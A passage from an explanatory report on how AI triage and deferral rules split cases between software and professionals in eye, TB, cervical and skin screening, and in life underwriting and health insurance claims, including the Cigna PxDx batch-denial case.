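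Companies have been closely involved in much of the recent research. The maker of the handheld version funded its study. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for the maker of a competing system, tested that system on more than 1,200 patients in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*. *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading* (Karabeg, Petrovski and colleagues, 2025), which compared human and automated grading in Oslo, has a co-author from Eyenuk, the maker of EyeArt. A service choosing between these products should test them on its own patients and cameras.

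### Tuberculosis

About 10.7 million people fell ill with tuberculosis (TB) in 2024 and 1.23 million died of it, according to *Bridging the analog divide*. More than 60% of people with TB report no cough, so programmes that wait for symptoms miss many of them. A chest X-ray can reveal the disease earlier, but many of the places with the most TB have few people who can read one.

In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended that TB programmes may use software "in place of human readers" to interpret X-rays of people aged 15 and over. The software gives each X-ray a score. If the score is above the programme's cut-off, a laboratory tests the person's sputum (mucus coughed up from the lungs) for TB. If it is below, the person usually goes home without further tests. The software therefore decides who gets the laboratory test, but the diagnosis comes from the test itself.

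WHO made the recommendation conditional and rated the evidence as low certainty. It compared software with human readers in three evaluations but could not combine the results, so its *Summary of the evidence and rationale* reports accuracy only as ranges. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* reports that later studies found the software about as accurate as human readers. EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025) reports that WHO had assessed three products by 2021 and approved six in June 2025. One Romanian project, described in *Artificial intelligence*, has used such software to screen more than 90,000 people.

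WHO sets no universal cut-off, because the same score can mean different things in different places. *Beyond overall accuracy* notes that sensitivity and specificity at a fixed score vary between countries and studies. WHO advises each programme to run a calibration study, which could work as follows.

1. X-ray a sample of local people and record their scores.
2. Test everyone's sputum, including that of people with low scores.
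3. For each possible cut-off, count the TB cases it would find and the sputum tests it would require.
4. Choose the cut-off that finds the most cases with the tests the programme can afford.

Suppose 10,000 people attend and 100 have TB. At a low cut-off, with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, the programme finds 90 cases and needs 2,070 sputum tests. At a higher cut-off, with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, it finds 80 cases and needs 1,070 tests. The lower cut-off therefore requires 100 extra tests for each extra case found. A programme that can provide only 1,200 tests has to use the higher cut-off, even though it misses twice as many people with TB.

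The second step is expensive, and many studies have skipped it. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* reports that most research covered people who already had symptoms, or tested people without symptoms only if their X-rays looked suspicious. Such studies cannot show how many cases fall below the cut-off. A programme should also recalibrate after a software update, because the new version may score the same X-ray differently.

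Image quality is a particular problem for TB programmes. WHO's recommendation covers digital X-rays, but many clinics in poorer countries still print theirs on film. A cut-off score chosen using digital images may not suit photographs of film. If the software cannot score an X-ray, the programme should repeat it or test the person's sputum.

### Cervical smears

A laboratory technician checks a cervical smear by searching a slide of cells under a microscope for signs of cancer or its early stages. The American company NeoPath built a machine called AutoPap to do part of this work. Laboratories first used it to double-check slides that technicians had already called normal.

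NeoPath then asked the FDA to let AutoPap screen slides first. An advisory panel rejected the request in September 1996, and the company later submitted data from about 31,500 slides, according to Citeline's *In Brief*. The FDA approved this use in 1998. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath’s AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* reports that in a study of more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories, AutoPap reduced missed disease and false alarms compared with ordinary practice.

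Under the approval, reproduced by the device database beudamed, AutoPap could mark up to 25% of the slides it processed successfully as needing no further review, and the laboratory could file those without anyone looking at them. It also had to pick out at least 15% for a second human reading. Technicians had to read the slides it could not process, and laboratories could not use it on slides from women they considered high-risk.

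For every 1,000 slides, the machine could remove up to 250 first readings but required at least 150 second readings. The net saving was at most 100 readings, though a laboratory that already rechecked some of its slides would have saved more. The approval in effect shifted most of the time technicians saved to rechecking the riskiest slides.

AutoPap's successor, BD FocalPoint, kept the "No Further Review" group and sorted the other slides into five levels of risk, according to AACC's *BD FocalPoint™ Slide Profiler*. FocalPoint was still in production in November 2021, when the FDA approved new parts for it. With Hologic's newer system, a person judges every slide, using the full image and a gallery of the most suspicious cells gathered by the AI, according to Innolitics' *Genius™ Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius™ Cervical AI algorithm*. The gallery can shorten every reading, whereas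 AutoPap could eliminate at most a quarter of readings.

### Skin lesions

Family doctors in England send more than 650,000 people a year for urgent skin cancer checks, and only about 6% turn out to have cancer. The NHS has too few dermatologists to see them all quickly. DERM, an AI system made by the London company Skin Analytics, can discharge some of these patients without a dermatologist looking at their case.

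A trained staff member photographs the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. If DERM labels the lesion benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with advice to watch for changes. If DERM flags it as possible cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case. When a lesion has features of several types, DERM reports the most serious type.

About a quarter of lesions are unsuitable for DERM, for example because they are under a nail or covered by hair, and others produce poor photographs. Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, followed the first 1,230 lesions that one hospital service in north-west England put through DERM. DERM could not use the image for 208 of them (17%), so a dermatologist reviewed it instead.

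In *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), NICE, which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use, reviewed evidence on DERM, an AI system for assessing skin lesions. In the company's data from NHS services, DERM found 97% of skin cancers. In one study, DERM found 94.0% of cancers and dermatologists who saw only photographs found 97.0%. In another, DERM found 96.0% and dermatologists who saw patients in person found 93.8%. Either difference could be due to chance.

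DERM's specificity is much less certain. The company's economic model assumed 42%, while studies at NHS sites found 70% to 73%. The table shows how this difference affects results for 1,000 suitable lesions, 60 of them cancers, assuming 97% sensitivity.

| | Specificity 42% | Specificity 73% |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers discharged by mistake | About 2 | About 2 |
| Harmless lesions discharged | 395 | 686 |
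| Harmless lesions sent to a dermatologist | 545 | 254 |

The number of missed cancers is the same in both columns, but the work saved differs greatly. At the lower specificity, DERM would discharge about 40% of suitable lesions, or 30% of all referrals, since a quarter of referrals are unsuitable. That matches the estimate in NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*.

Merron (2026), a British health minister, wrote in a parliamentary answer, *Skin Cancer*, that DERM tells benign lesions from cancers with "nearly 99.7% accuracy". This is probably its negative predictive value, which by the same arithmetic is 99.5% in the first column and 99.7% in the second. Discharging lesions at random would give a negative predictive value of 94%. The 99.7% figure cannot be overall accuracy, because DERM sends at least a quarter of harmless lesions to a dermatologist.

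NICE's draft guidance had called only for more research, but in May 2025 NICE allowed the NHS to use DERM for three years, subject to several conditions.

- The company must collect evidence on how DERM affects dermatologists' workload and how accurate it is on black and brown skin. NICE can withdraw its approval if the evidence does not arrive.
- A health professional must review every lesion on black or brown skin. In one of the main studies no participants had black skin, and in another only 1% did.
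- Services must monitor DERM's accuracy regularly and add safeguards, such as human review, where necessary.

NHS England also tells hospitals to get each patient's informed consent, and suggests having a clinician check DERM's decisions at first. By one estimate, checking every discharge would raise sensitivity for cancer from about 95% to 98%. But at two hospital trusts, reviewers overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's proposed discharges, which would remove much of the saving.

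At Earnshaw and colleagues' hospital, dermatologists reviewed every discharge that DERM proposed. Of 311 reviewed lesions that DERM had been able to diagnose, they sent 80 to a clinic. Four of these were cancers that DERM had called benign, about 1 in 78 of the 311. Three were basal cell carcinomas, which rarely spread, and one was a more dangerous squamous cell carcinoma. The researchers conclude that removing human review may be premature.

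Their study also reports a higher sensitivity for DERM than for dermatologists, 95.3% against 88.5%, but this comparison is weak because it includes only biopsied lesions. Most lesions that DERM called benign were never biopsied. The dermatologists had also been suspicious enough to order a biopsy even when cancer was not their first guess.

Since March 2026, NICE has considered it useful but no longer essential for the company to compare DERM's accuracy with that of dermatologists viewing photographs, according to its *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies*. NICE could therefore approve DERM for routine use without firmer evidence on whether DERM or the dermatologists miss more cancers.

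Use of DERM is growing quickly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* that 25 NHS trusts already use it and that all 18 trusts in south-east England will start from autumn 2026. The company behind DERM says it has assessed more than 250,000 patients.

### Why these checks suit AI

Each of these services uses the software for a narrow task. A TB programme, for instance, uses a chest X-ray only to decide whether to test someone's sputum, so the software may not flag a lung tumour on the same image. DERM assesses only the lesion in the photograph, while a dermatologist who sees the patient can examine the rest of the skin.

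In all four services, the software can end a patient's check only by finding nothing wrong. If it flags a problem, a person or a laboratory test must confirm it, so a false alarm takes time and causes worry but does not lead straight to treatment. Unreadable images should also go to a person or a further test. Sending cases on in this way protects patients only if the next step is prompt. In Earnshaw's study, three lesions that DERM labelled as a pre-cancer turned out to be cancer, including an invasive melanoma. A hospital that put suspected pre-cancers in a slow queue would have delayed those diagnoses.

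A later test can catch cases the software missed, but not every service offers one. People with diabetes should have another eye check within a year or two, and women who have smears are usually invited back after a few years. A TB campaign may never return to the same village. DERM's patients have no scheduled second check, so a missed cancer is found only if the patient notices a change and goes back to the doctor. Patient representatives on NICE's committee worried that people would not trust a discharge by AI and would return to their family doctor. These visits would use up some of the time saved, but they are the main protection against DERM's mistakes.

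These conditions may not hold when a company offers the same software in a new setting. Skin Analytics (2026) announced DERM Zero in June, which works with an ordinary smartphone in places such as pharmacies, without the magnifying lens or a hospital appointment. People there may not have seen a doctor first, and the pictures will be less detailed. NICE did not assess DERM for use before a doctor's referral, so its approval does not support this use.

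## Routing each case by the AI's confidence

In the eye, tuberculosis and skin services, software can end a check only when it finds nothing wrong. Under confidence-based deferral, the AI also decides cases in which it is confident that something is wrong, and professionals decide only the uncertain cases. The simplest versions use only the AI's confidence, while later ones also estimate how well the professional would do on the same case.

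### One cut-off

In selective prediction, the AI answers only the cases where its confidence reaches a cut-off and leaves the rest to someone else. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers. A higher cut-off lowers coverage and should make the remaining answers more accurate.

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) tested this on 10,000 hospital stays from MIMIC-IV, a database of patient records. Software assigned each stay to one of 12 care pathways. These assignments could help decide which treatment requests need manual review.

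| Cut-off | Stays the software decides | Accuracy on those stays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 34.8% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 64.3% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 86.4% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 93.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 98.6% |

The software was right only about a third of the time overall, but almost always right on its 90 or so most confident answers. People would still have to handle the other 9,900 stays. A good confidence score can therefore make a weak AI fairly safe to use, but the AI won't save much work. Doku did not measure how well people would do on the stays left to them.

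### Two cut-offs with people in the middle

For a yes-or-no question such as whether a scan shows cancer, an organisation can set a lower and an upper cut-off for the AI's score. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, call this decision referral. They simulated it with old mammograms from the German screening programme. The AI cleared scans below the lower cut-off and flagged scans above the upper one. For scans in between, the researchers used the verdict a radiologist had given at the time.

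The researchers used one set of scans to choose the pair of cut-offs that raised sensitivity the most without lowering specificity. They then tested the cut-offs on 82,851 scans from two sites that were not involved in developing the AI. The last row of the table shows the radiologist's figures plus the published gains.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
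| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.4% |

The AI performed worse than the radiologists overall, but it improved the result because it outperformed them on the scans where it was confident. Its accuracy score was 0.951 on all scans and 0.982 on the ones it decided.

The gains are modest in absolute terms. At a rate of 6 cancers per 1,000 women, a single radiologist would find one more cancer for every 6,400 women screened and raise about 10 fewer false alarms per 1,000. These figures apply before the consensus meeting, which would have dismissed some of the false alarms anyway. The data included only cancers that screening had found, so the simulation could not count those that both radiologists missed. Vara, which sells screening software, paid for the study and employed several of the researchers.

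The AI correctly cleared 63% of scans. At PRAIM's median reading times for tagged and untagged scans, this would save about 48% of reading time, because normal scans are quicker to read.

### A rule that also considers the professional

A cut-off on the AI's confidence doesn't account for how likely the person who receives the case is to be right. Deferring helps only if that person is more likely to be right than the AI, so the best rule compares the two probabilities.

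- a is the AI's highest class probability, meaning the probability it gives to its favourite answer.
- h is the probability that the professional would get this case right.

If all mistakes are equally bad and the professional's time is free, the AI should defer whenever h is greater than a. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, derive this version. To include time, suppose that a mistake costs L and a professional's reading costs k. The expected cost is L × (1 − a) if the AI decides and L × (1 − h) + k if the professional does. The AI should therefore defer when

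h > a + k / L

If a reading costs $10 and a mistake costs $500, k / L is 0.02, so the professional's accuracy has to exceed the AI's by more than 2 percentage points to justify the reading. The table compares this rule with a simple cut-off that sends a case to the professional whenever the AI's confidence is below 80%.

| AI's highest probability (a) | Professional's chance of being right (h) | Simple cut-off sends the case to | Best rule sends the case to |
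|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | Professional | AI |
| 60% | 75% | Professional | Professional |
| 90% | 91% | AI | AI |
| 90% | 97% | AI | Professional |

In the first row, the AI's confidence is low, but it should still keep the case. Out of 100 such cases, it would get 40 wrong, while professionals would get 45 wrong and cost $1,000 in reading time. This could happen with a faint shadow on an X-ray that misleads almost everyone. In the last row, the AI's confidence is fairly high, but it should still hand the case over.

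If one kind of mistake, such as missing a cancer, is much worse than another, the rule should compare the expected harm of the AI's decision with that of the professional's, instead of comparing their chances of error. If staff can review only a fixed number of cases, as in many fraud teams, they should first get the cases where they would improve most on the AI's decision.

Software can learn this rule from past cases. This is called learning to defer. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes the standard method, which Mozannar and Sontag developed in 2020. The software assigns percentages that add up to 100% to the possible answers and one extra option, "defer". For each training case, it receives the following penalty.

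Penalty = −log(share given to the correct answer) − m × log(share given to "defer")

Here m is 1 if the professional got the case right and 0 otherwise. Training therefore moves the software towards the correct answer, and towards "defer" on the kinds of cases that the professional gets right. The average penalty is lowest when the shares are proportional to the answers' probabilities and h. In the first row of the table, with two possible answers, those numbers are 60, 40 and 55, so the shares are 39%, 26% and 35%. The AI keeps the case because the largest share belongs to an answer.

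### How CoDoC learns when to defer

CoDoC, which Google researchers published in 2023, applies this comparison to an existing medical AI without changing the AI. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) write in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* that fitting CoDoC requires three facts about each past case: the AI's score from 0 to 1, the clinician's interpretation, and whether the patient had the disease, as shown by a biopsy or other follow-up. It does not require the images.

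1. CoDoC looks at how often the AI and the clinicians were right at each level of the AI's score.
2. It calculates an "advantage function", which shows where one does better than the other.
3. For a new patient, it takes the AI's score and either accepts the AI's decision or defers to the clinicians.

The result usually resembles decision referral, with the AI deciding the cases with the highest and lowest scores and clinicians deciding the rest. However, CoDoC sets the limits by comparing the AI's performance with the clinicians'. It treats all cases with the same score alike, so it cannot distinguish an X-ray that is hard for everyone from one that is hard only for the AI.

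On old British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading with arbitration, at the same false-negative rate, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. Dvijotham and Cemgil describe this as a reduction "without missing any true positives", which overstates the result. CoDoC missed as many cancers as double reading did, but it could have missed some that the radiologists found and found others that they missed.

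The researchers also tested CoDoC on chest X-rays used to decide who needs a tuberculosis test. With three of five commercial AI products, it cut false positives by 5% to 15% at the same false-negative rate, compared with the AI alone and with clinicians. It did not achieve this with the other two, so adding such a rule may not improve the product a service has bought.

The results for CoDoC and decision referral both came from past cases. Later studies tested parts of the idea in live screening. In PRAIM, Eisemann and colleagues combined a "normal" tag with a safety net for suspicious scans, but radiologists still read every scan and rejected many of the alerts, whereas Leibig's simulation had assumed that the AI's confident verdicts would always stand. The AITIC trial in Córdoba tested clearing low-scoring scans, but every woman also had two human readings. Both PRAIM and AITIC used cut-offs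 on the AI's score and did not estimate how well the professional would do on each case.

### Choosing whether to show the AI's opinion

A router (the software that assigns cases) can also decide whether the professional should see the AI's opinion. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) trained a router to choose among three options: let the AI decide, send the case to a radiologist, or send the radiologist both the case and the AI's opinion.

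Their main test used Collab-CXR, a public dataset of 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI help. The dataset appears to come from the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. The table shows accuracy on Collab-CXR and two larger datasets.

| Dataset | AI alone | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI | Router with two options | Router with three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
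| Collab-CXR | 92.0% | 91.9% | 92.3% | 92.0% | 97.5% |
| CheXpert | 91.0% | 90.2% | 90.1% | 95.0% | 98.8% |
| VinDr-CXR | 93.3% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

Only the Collab-CXR results use real readings by radiologists who had AI help. For the other two datasets, the researchers simulated the AI and the assisted radiologists by changing correct answers to wrong ones at a set rate for each finding. A router that learns those rates will do well, but real mistakes may be less regular.

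Even the Collab-CXR result needs confirmation. The best router did just as well when its only input was which of 14 findings was in question, such as a fracture or fluid around the lung, and adding the image did not improve it. The router was in effect choosing one arrangement for each finding, which a hospital could do with a short list and no special software.

The size of the gain is also surprising, because Agarwal and colleagues found that an assisted radiologist was rarely the best choice. They studied two broad findings and included the cost of the radiologist's time, while Sun and colleagues studied more findings and measured only accuracy. Sun and colleagues also pooled the radiologists who read each X-ray into one hypothetical expert, which hides differences between individuals. A hospital would need to see similar results for individual radiologists before relying on such a router.

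### When confidence is a poor guide

Raising the cut-off improves the AI's accuracy only if its more confident answers are more often correct. More precisely, Doku states that accuracy within any band of confidence scores must be no higher than accuracy on all the cases above that band. An organisation can check this by sorting past cases into bands. In the hospital records, accuracy rose steadily across five bands, from 23% in the lowest to 94% in the highest.

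An AI's confidence can become a poor guide to its accuracy when the world changes. Doku trained software to predict film ratings and measured its confidence by how many past ratings it had for each user and film. When the test involved new users, leaving out the least confident predictions steadily reduced the average error. When it involved later ratings by existing users, leaving out the least confident 10% reduced the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but leaving out 25% raised it to 1.035, worse than leaving out none. The software was most confident about people who had rated many films, but some of those people had changed their tastes.

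Doku got a better measure of confidence by training five versions of the software and treating disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. Leaving out the 25% of predictions with the most disagreement reduced the error from 1.024 to 1.001. Films are very different from medicine, but a hospital could face the same problem after replacing its X-ray machines. An AI that bases its confidence on how many similar patients it has seen may be just as confident as before, even though the new images look different.

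Sometimes the confidence score is badly designed. In one set of advertising data, a hand-made score ranked its groups in the wrong order. People in the low-confidence group bought something 9.3% of the time, compared with 6.9% in the medium group. A simple statistical model using the same information ranked the groups correctly.

Selective prediction only needs confidence scores that rank cases correctly, but comparing the AI with a professional also requires calibrated probabilities. Suppose the AI reports 95% confidence on a group of cases but gets only 85% of them right, while professionals would get 90% right. A router that relies on the reported confidence will assign these cases to the AI, which will make 5 more mistakes per 100 cases than professionals would. CoDoC avoids this problem because it learns how accurate the AI was at each score instead of treating the score as a probability.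 It still depends on that relationship staying the same after fitting.

### Information that the router lacks

The router also has to predict where the professional will do better than the AI. Nalisnick and colleagues show that this gets harder as the professional's expertise becomes more specific. If the router could predict every correct answer the professional would give, it could make the decisions without the professional.

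The problem is worst when the professional has information that the software lacks. Suppose that an AI is right on 80% of a certain kind of case. A doctor is right on 95% of them if she already knows the patient and on 60% if she does not, and she knows half of the patients. Her average is 77.5%, so a router without data on which patients she knows will give every case to the AI, and 80% of the decisions will be right. With that data, it could send her only the patients she knows and reach 87.5%. The fix here is simply to record whether the doctor has treated the patient before and give that fact to the router, but much of what professionals notice is harder to record.

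Nalisnick and colleagues also recommend that the router use the AI's probabilities when estimating whether the professional will be right. Most existing designs base this estimate only on the case itself.

If a case is missing important information, it may be too early for either the AI or a professional to decide. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) tests clinical language models that can answer, defer, or ask for more information. The cases were invented, and the researchers do not consider the method ready for clinics. One risk they mention is that a model may keep asking questions without improving its decision.

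### Professionals whose accuracy changes during the day

Most deferral rules assume that a professional's accuracy doesn't change with the time of day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity on mammograms fell from 82.7% early in the morning to 71.7% late in the morning. If an AI correctly cleared 78% of similar healthy scans, it would do worse than the radiologists early in the morning but better later, so the right route would depend on the time.

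*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes FALCON, a router that counts how many cases it has already sent to the professional. FALCON is designed for people who warm up, reach a peak and then tire. One simulated expert starts a session of 100 cases at 90% accuracy, reaches 100% after 5 cases, drops to 85% after about 38 and eventually approaches 70%. FALCON learns to reserve the expert for cases that the AI is likely to get wrong, while keeping the number of cases it sends within set limits.

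On four collections of images, FALCON was more accurate than existing deferral methods at every level of coverage. But the tests used simulated people, who tired exactly as the researchers had assumed. Their mistakes depended only on tiredness, so they were no more likely to misread a difficult image than an easy one. The tests show that a router can make use of fatigue that follows a known pattern, but not that radiologists' fatigue follows that pattern.

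Mou and colleagues do not assume a pattern. Their router uses the correctness of the expert's recent answers and adjusts as the expert's accuracy rises or falls. It did better than ordinary learning to defer in three sets of simulations. In practice, the router needs prompt feedback on whether the expert was right. In breast screening, a biopsy result may take days or weeks and a missed cancer may take years to appear, so the router could not adjust in time if a radiologist read less accurately one morning. A hospital could instead measure how its radiologists' accuracy changes with the number of cases they have read, then limit the length of a session.

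### Professionals who see only the deferred cases

A deferral rule is trained on professionals' accuracy across all kinds of cases, but once it is in use, they see only the cases it sends them. Their accuracy could fall because they no longer have easy cases between the hard ones, or rise because they expect each case to be difficult.

Routing by confidence changes the mix of cases people receive as well as their difficulty. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) applied three deferral methods to detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Only 3.2% of the training X-rays showed one. When the methods sent 10% of X-rays to people, those X-rays included 38% to 48% of all the collapsed lungs. In 1,000 X-rays with the same mix, people would receive 100, of which 12 to 15 would show a collapsed lung, about four or five times the usual share. Sending these cases to people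 may well be sensible, but it gives them a very different mix from the one they are used to.

To test whether such a change affects people, the researchers asked 226 members of the public to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. The share of smooth pictures differed between groups, but every group's pictures came from the same two pools, so no group had harder ones. Participants correctly identified 79% of the smooth pictures when 10% of all the pictures were smooth, 72% when half were, and 62% when 90% were.

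The pattern suggests that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. In the uneven groups, their changes of answer were less accurate after longer runs. Radiologists may not react this way, since they know that most scans are normal. Their better-known problem is overlooking diseases they rarely see, and a batch with more disease could help with that. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the mix of deferred cases may be uneven, which takes almost no effort.

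Some evidence also suggests that people can cope with receiving only the doubtful cases. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, accuracy under such a division was within 0.3 percentage points of the prediction from V(x), which the researchers had measured on people who judged every kind of statement. But fact-checkers who judge 30 statements online are under less strain than radiologists who read difficult scans all day, so a service should measure its professionals' accuracy again after the change.

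### Collecting cases that both have judged

Setting up a router requires past cases with the AI's score, a professional's independent answer and the correct answer. Dvijotham and Cemgil say that CoDoC typically needs only a few hundred such cases. That may be enough where disease is common, but 300 consecutive women at breast screening would include about 2 with cancer. A screening service would have to add many known cancer cases to its sample and then correct for the added cases, as Leibig and colleagues did.

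Comparing the AI with the professional precisely requires many cases. If exactly one of them is right on 20% of cases in a band of scores, estimating the gap between their accuracies to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 300 cases in that band, or 3,000 for ten bands. A single comparison of their sensitivity at that precision would take about 300 cancers, about the number expected among 50,000 screened women. Comparing individual radiologists would take many more cases, so most services will have to use an average across radiologists, and may therefore send difficult cases to someone who is bad at them.

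The router can also inherit the professionals' biases if their opinions serve as the correct answers. Suppose that doctors at a hospital often overlook a disease in young women, and the hospital uses their agreed diagnosis as the truth. When the AI correctly detects the disease in a young woman, the hospital records the AI as wrong and the doctors as right. The router then learns to send young women to the doctors, who will keep missing the disease. If the hospital used biopsy results or later follow-up as the truth instead, the router could learn to leave more of these cases to the AI. Mou and colleagues cite early work on learning to defer in which accounting for an expert's biases improved both accuracy and fairness.

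Biopsies only partly solve the problem, because doctors order them mainly for patients they suspect are ill. If doctors never test the young women whose disease they overlook, the records will still list them as healthy. To find these errors, the hospital has to follow up some patients whom the doctors called healthy but the AI did not.

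## Automatic decisions with human referral in underwriting, claims and fraud alerts

Insurers and banks can estimate what many of their mistakes cost in dollars, and so calculate which cases are worth a person's time. Life insurance applications, medical claims and suspicious payments can all go through straight-through processing, in which software decides the easy cases and people decide the rest. The three differ in who is harmed by a mistake and whether anyone ever notices it.

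### Life insurance applications

An American who applies for a large life insurance policy traditionally gives blood and urine samples and has a medical examination. Accelerated underwriting skips these tests for applicants who look healthy based on other evidence.

1. The insurer checks whether the applicant's age, the type of policy and the amount of cover qualify for the quick route.
2. Software collects records such as prescriptions, driving history and earlier insurance applications, and combines them with the applicant's answers.
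3. If everything fits the insurer's rules, the software accepts the applicant and assigns a risk class, which sets the price. Otherwise an underwriter takes over and either accepts the applicant without tests or asks for them.

Many accelerated decisions still involve an underwriter. Gen Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), surveyed 30 American firms for its *Individual Life Next Gen Underwriting Survey* (2025). It found that about 12% of applications in 2024 were eligible for a fully automatic decision and another 47% for a quick route with human review, while 41% went through traditional underwriting.

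Some eligible applicants still have to take the tests. Klein and Li (2023) surveyed 24 insurers for the Society of Actuaries' *2022 Accelerated Underwriting Practices Survey Report*. On average, 59% of applications were eligible for the quick route in 2022, and insurers expected to waive the tests for 46% of those. Multiplying the two averages suggests that about 27% of applicants skipped the tests.

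In this design, the software does not need to refuse anyone. An applicant it wrongly rates as unhealthy loses some time and gives a blood sample. According to Gen Re, the median decision took 7 days on the quick route and 22 days on the traditional one. Simplified policies, which ask few health questions, differ because software can decline applicants automatically. Gen Re left these policies out of its survey.

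### What the skipped tests would have shown

The expensive mistake is to accept a sick applicant at a healthy person's price. Without checks, the insurer would discover such mistakes only when customers began to die earlier than expected. Insurers use two checks to find them sooner.

- In a random holdout, an applicant who has qualified to skip the tests takes them anyway. An insurer might choose every 10th or every 25th such applicant, then compare the quick decision with the one that the tests support.
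- In a post-issue audit, the insurer issues the policy first. It then obtains the customer's medical records and works out which risk class an underwriter would have chosen.

Klein and Li collected holdout results from 15 insurers. The table shows the averages for 2022, which include some forecasts. The third column contains Klein and Li's own assumptions about how each group's death rate compares with the rate the insurer priced for.

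| Result of the tests | Share of applicants | Assumed death rate | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better risk class | 8% | 75% | −2 points |
| Same class | 71% | 100% | 0 |
| Up to two classes worse | 13% | 125% | +3 points |
| More than two classes worse | 3% | 200% | +3 points |
| Undisclosed smoking | 3% | 200% | +3 points |
| Refused or postponed | 2% | 600% | +10 points |

Together, these effects would give these customers about 17% more deaths than the same number of fully tested ones, an increase insurers call mortality slippage. More than half of it comes from the 2% of applicants whom the insurer would have refused or postponed. An insurer that tests only 100 applicants might find none of these people or four of them, and its estimate would be 20 points higher with four than with none. Small samples may therefore partly explain why insurers' estimates ranged from −4%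 to 70%.

Seeman and Herzog (2024), in *Accelerated Underwriting*, pooled random checks on more than 33,000 people for the reinsurer Munich Re. In 81% of cases, the check led to the same risk class as the quick decision. They estimated slippage at 12% from holdouts and 15% from audits. Klein and Li's figures for 2022 were higher for holdouts (17%) than for audits (9%), but only six insurers supplied audit results.

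The checks also detect different problems. Laboratory tests can detect tobacco use that a doctor's notes omit, and 40% of the confirmed tobacco users in Munich Re's data had not disclosed their habit. Medical records can reveal past illnesses that blood and urine tests miss. About 10% of applicants withdraw when an insurer selects them for a holdout, and if some of them were hiding an illness, the holdout misses people it is meant to find. Seeman and Herzog recommend using both checks.

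An audit is harder on the customer, who already believes the policy is in force. All 15 insurers in Klein and Li's survey that run audits cancel at least some of the policies they should have declined. They cite false or missing answers as the grounds, so the insurer should bear the cost if an applicant was honest and the software overlooked a risk.

Insurers held out an average of 8% of eligible applicants in 2019 but 4% in 2022, mainly because one insurer cut back sharply. In Gen Re's 2025 survey, 59% of insurers used holdouts, while 14% used no such check before or after issue.

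Neither check measures deaths. In *Surprise Findings* (2026), PartnerRe expects credible death rates for accelerated policies to be many years away, because most programmes began in 2017 or 2018 and their customers are mostly young and healthy.

Some slippage can be worth accepting. *Measuring Mortality Slippage in Accelerated Underwriting* (Hu and Kocisak, 2026) describes a 35-year-old man who does not use tobacco and applies for $250,000 of cover for 20 years. If the quick route puts him in the best class when full underwriting would have put him in the standard one, the insurer's expected claims rise by $69 in today's money. If the quick route made this error for one in five such applicants, the average cost would be about $14 per applicant, and skipping the tests could easily save more than that. The same error costs far more with older customers or larger policies.

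Hu and Kocisak, who work for the reinsurer RGA, therefore recommend counting slippage in dollars when an insurer wants to save on testing. When it wants to sell more policies, they prefer percentages, because larger policies also bring in larger premiums. Some evidence suggests that the faster, automatic route helps sales. Gen Re reports that customers took up 86% of approved automatic applications and 63% of approved traditional ones. But the automatic route selects healthy people, who get better prices, so speed may explain only part of the gap.

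### Why many systems approve claims but do not deny them

When a doctor sends a health insurer a claim, software can check whether the plan covers the treatment and whether the codes on the claim are consistent. If the claim passes both checks, the insurer can pay immediately. Otherwise, a nurse usually screens the claim and a doctor employed by the insurer decides whether the treatment was medically necessary.

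A wrong payment costs the insurer money, and the insurer can look for such payments later in its own records, but a wrong denial harms the patient, who may not realise that it is wrong. Software that works from billing codes also lacks most of the information a doctor would need to judge the treatment. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer denies it on medical grounds.

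Proper review is expensive, however. Former insurance executives told ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, that processing a denial can cost a few hundred dollars. It was therefore cheaper to pay claims for low-cost tests without reviewing them.

### Denials that doctors signed in batches

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, found a cheaper way to refuse claims, according to a 2023 ProPublica investigation. Its staff listed the tests and procedures it accepted for particular illnesses, and a system called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") flagged claims that did not match the list. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, former employees said.

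Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months.

ProPublica also obtained a 2014 presentation about adding a nerve test to the list. Cigna had been paying for every such test without review. Its officials expected the change to produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. According to the presentation, the change would also "create a negative customer experience", but Cigna added the test.

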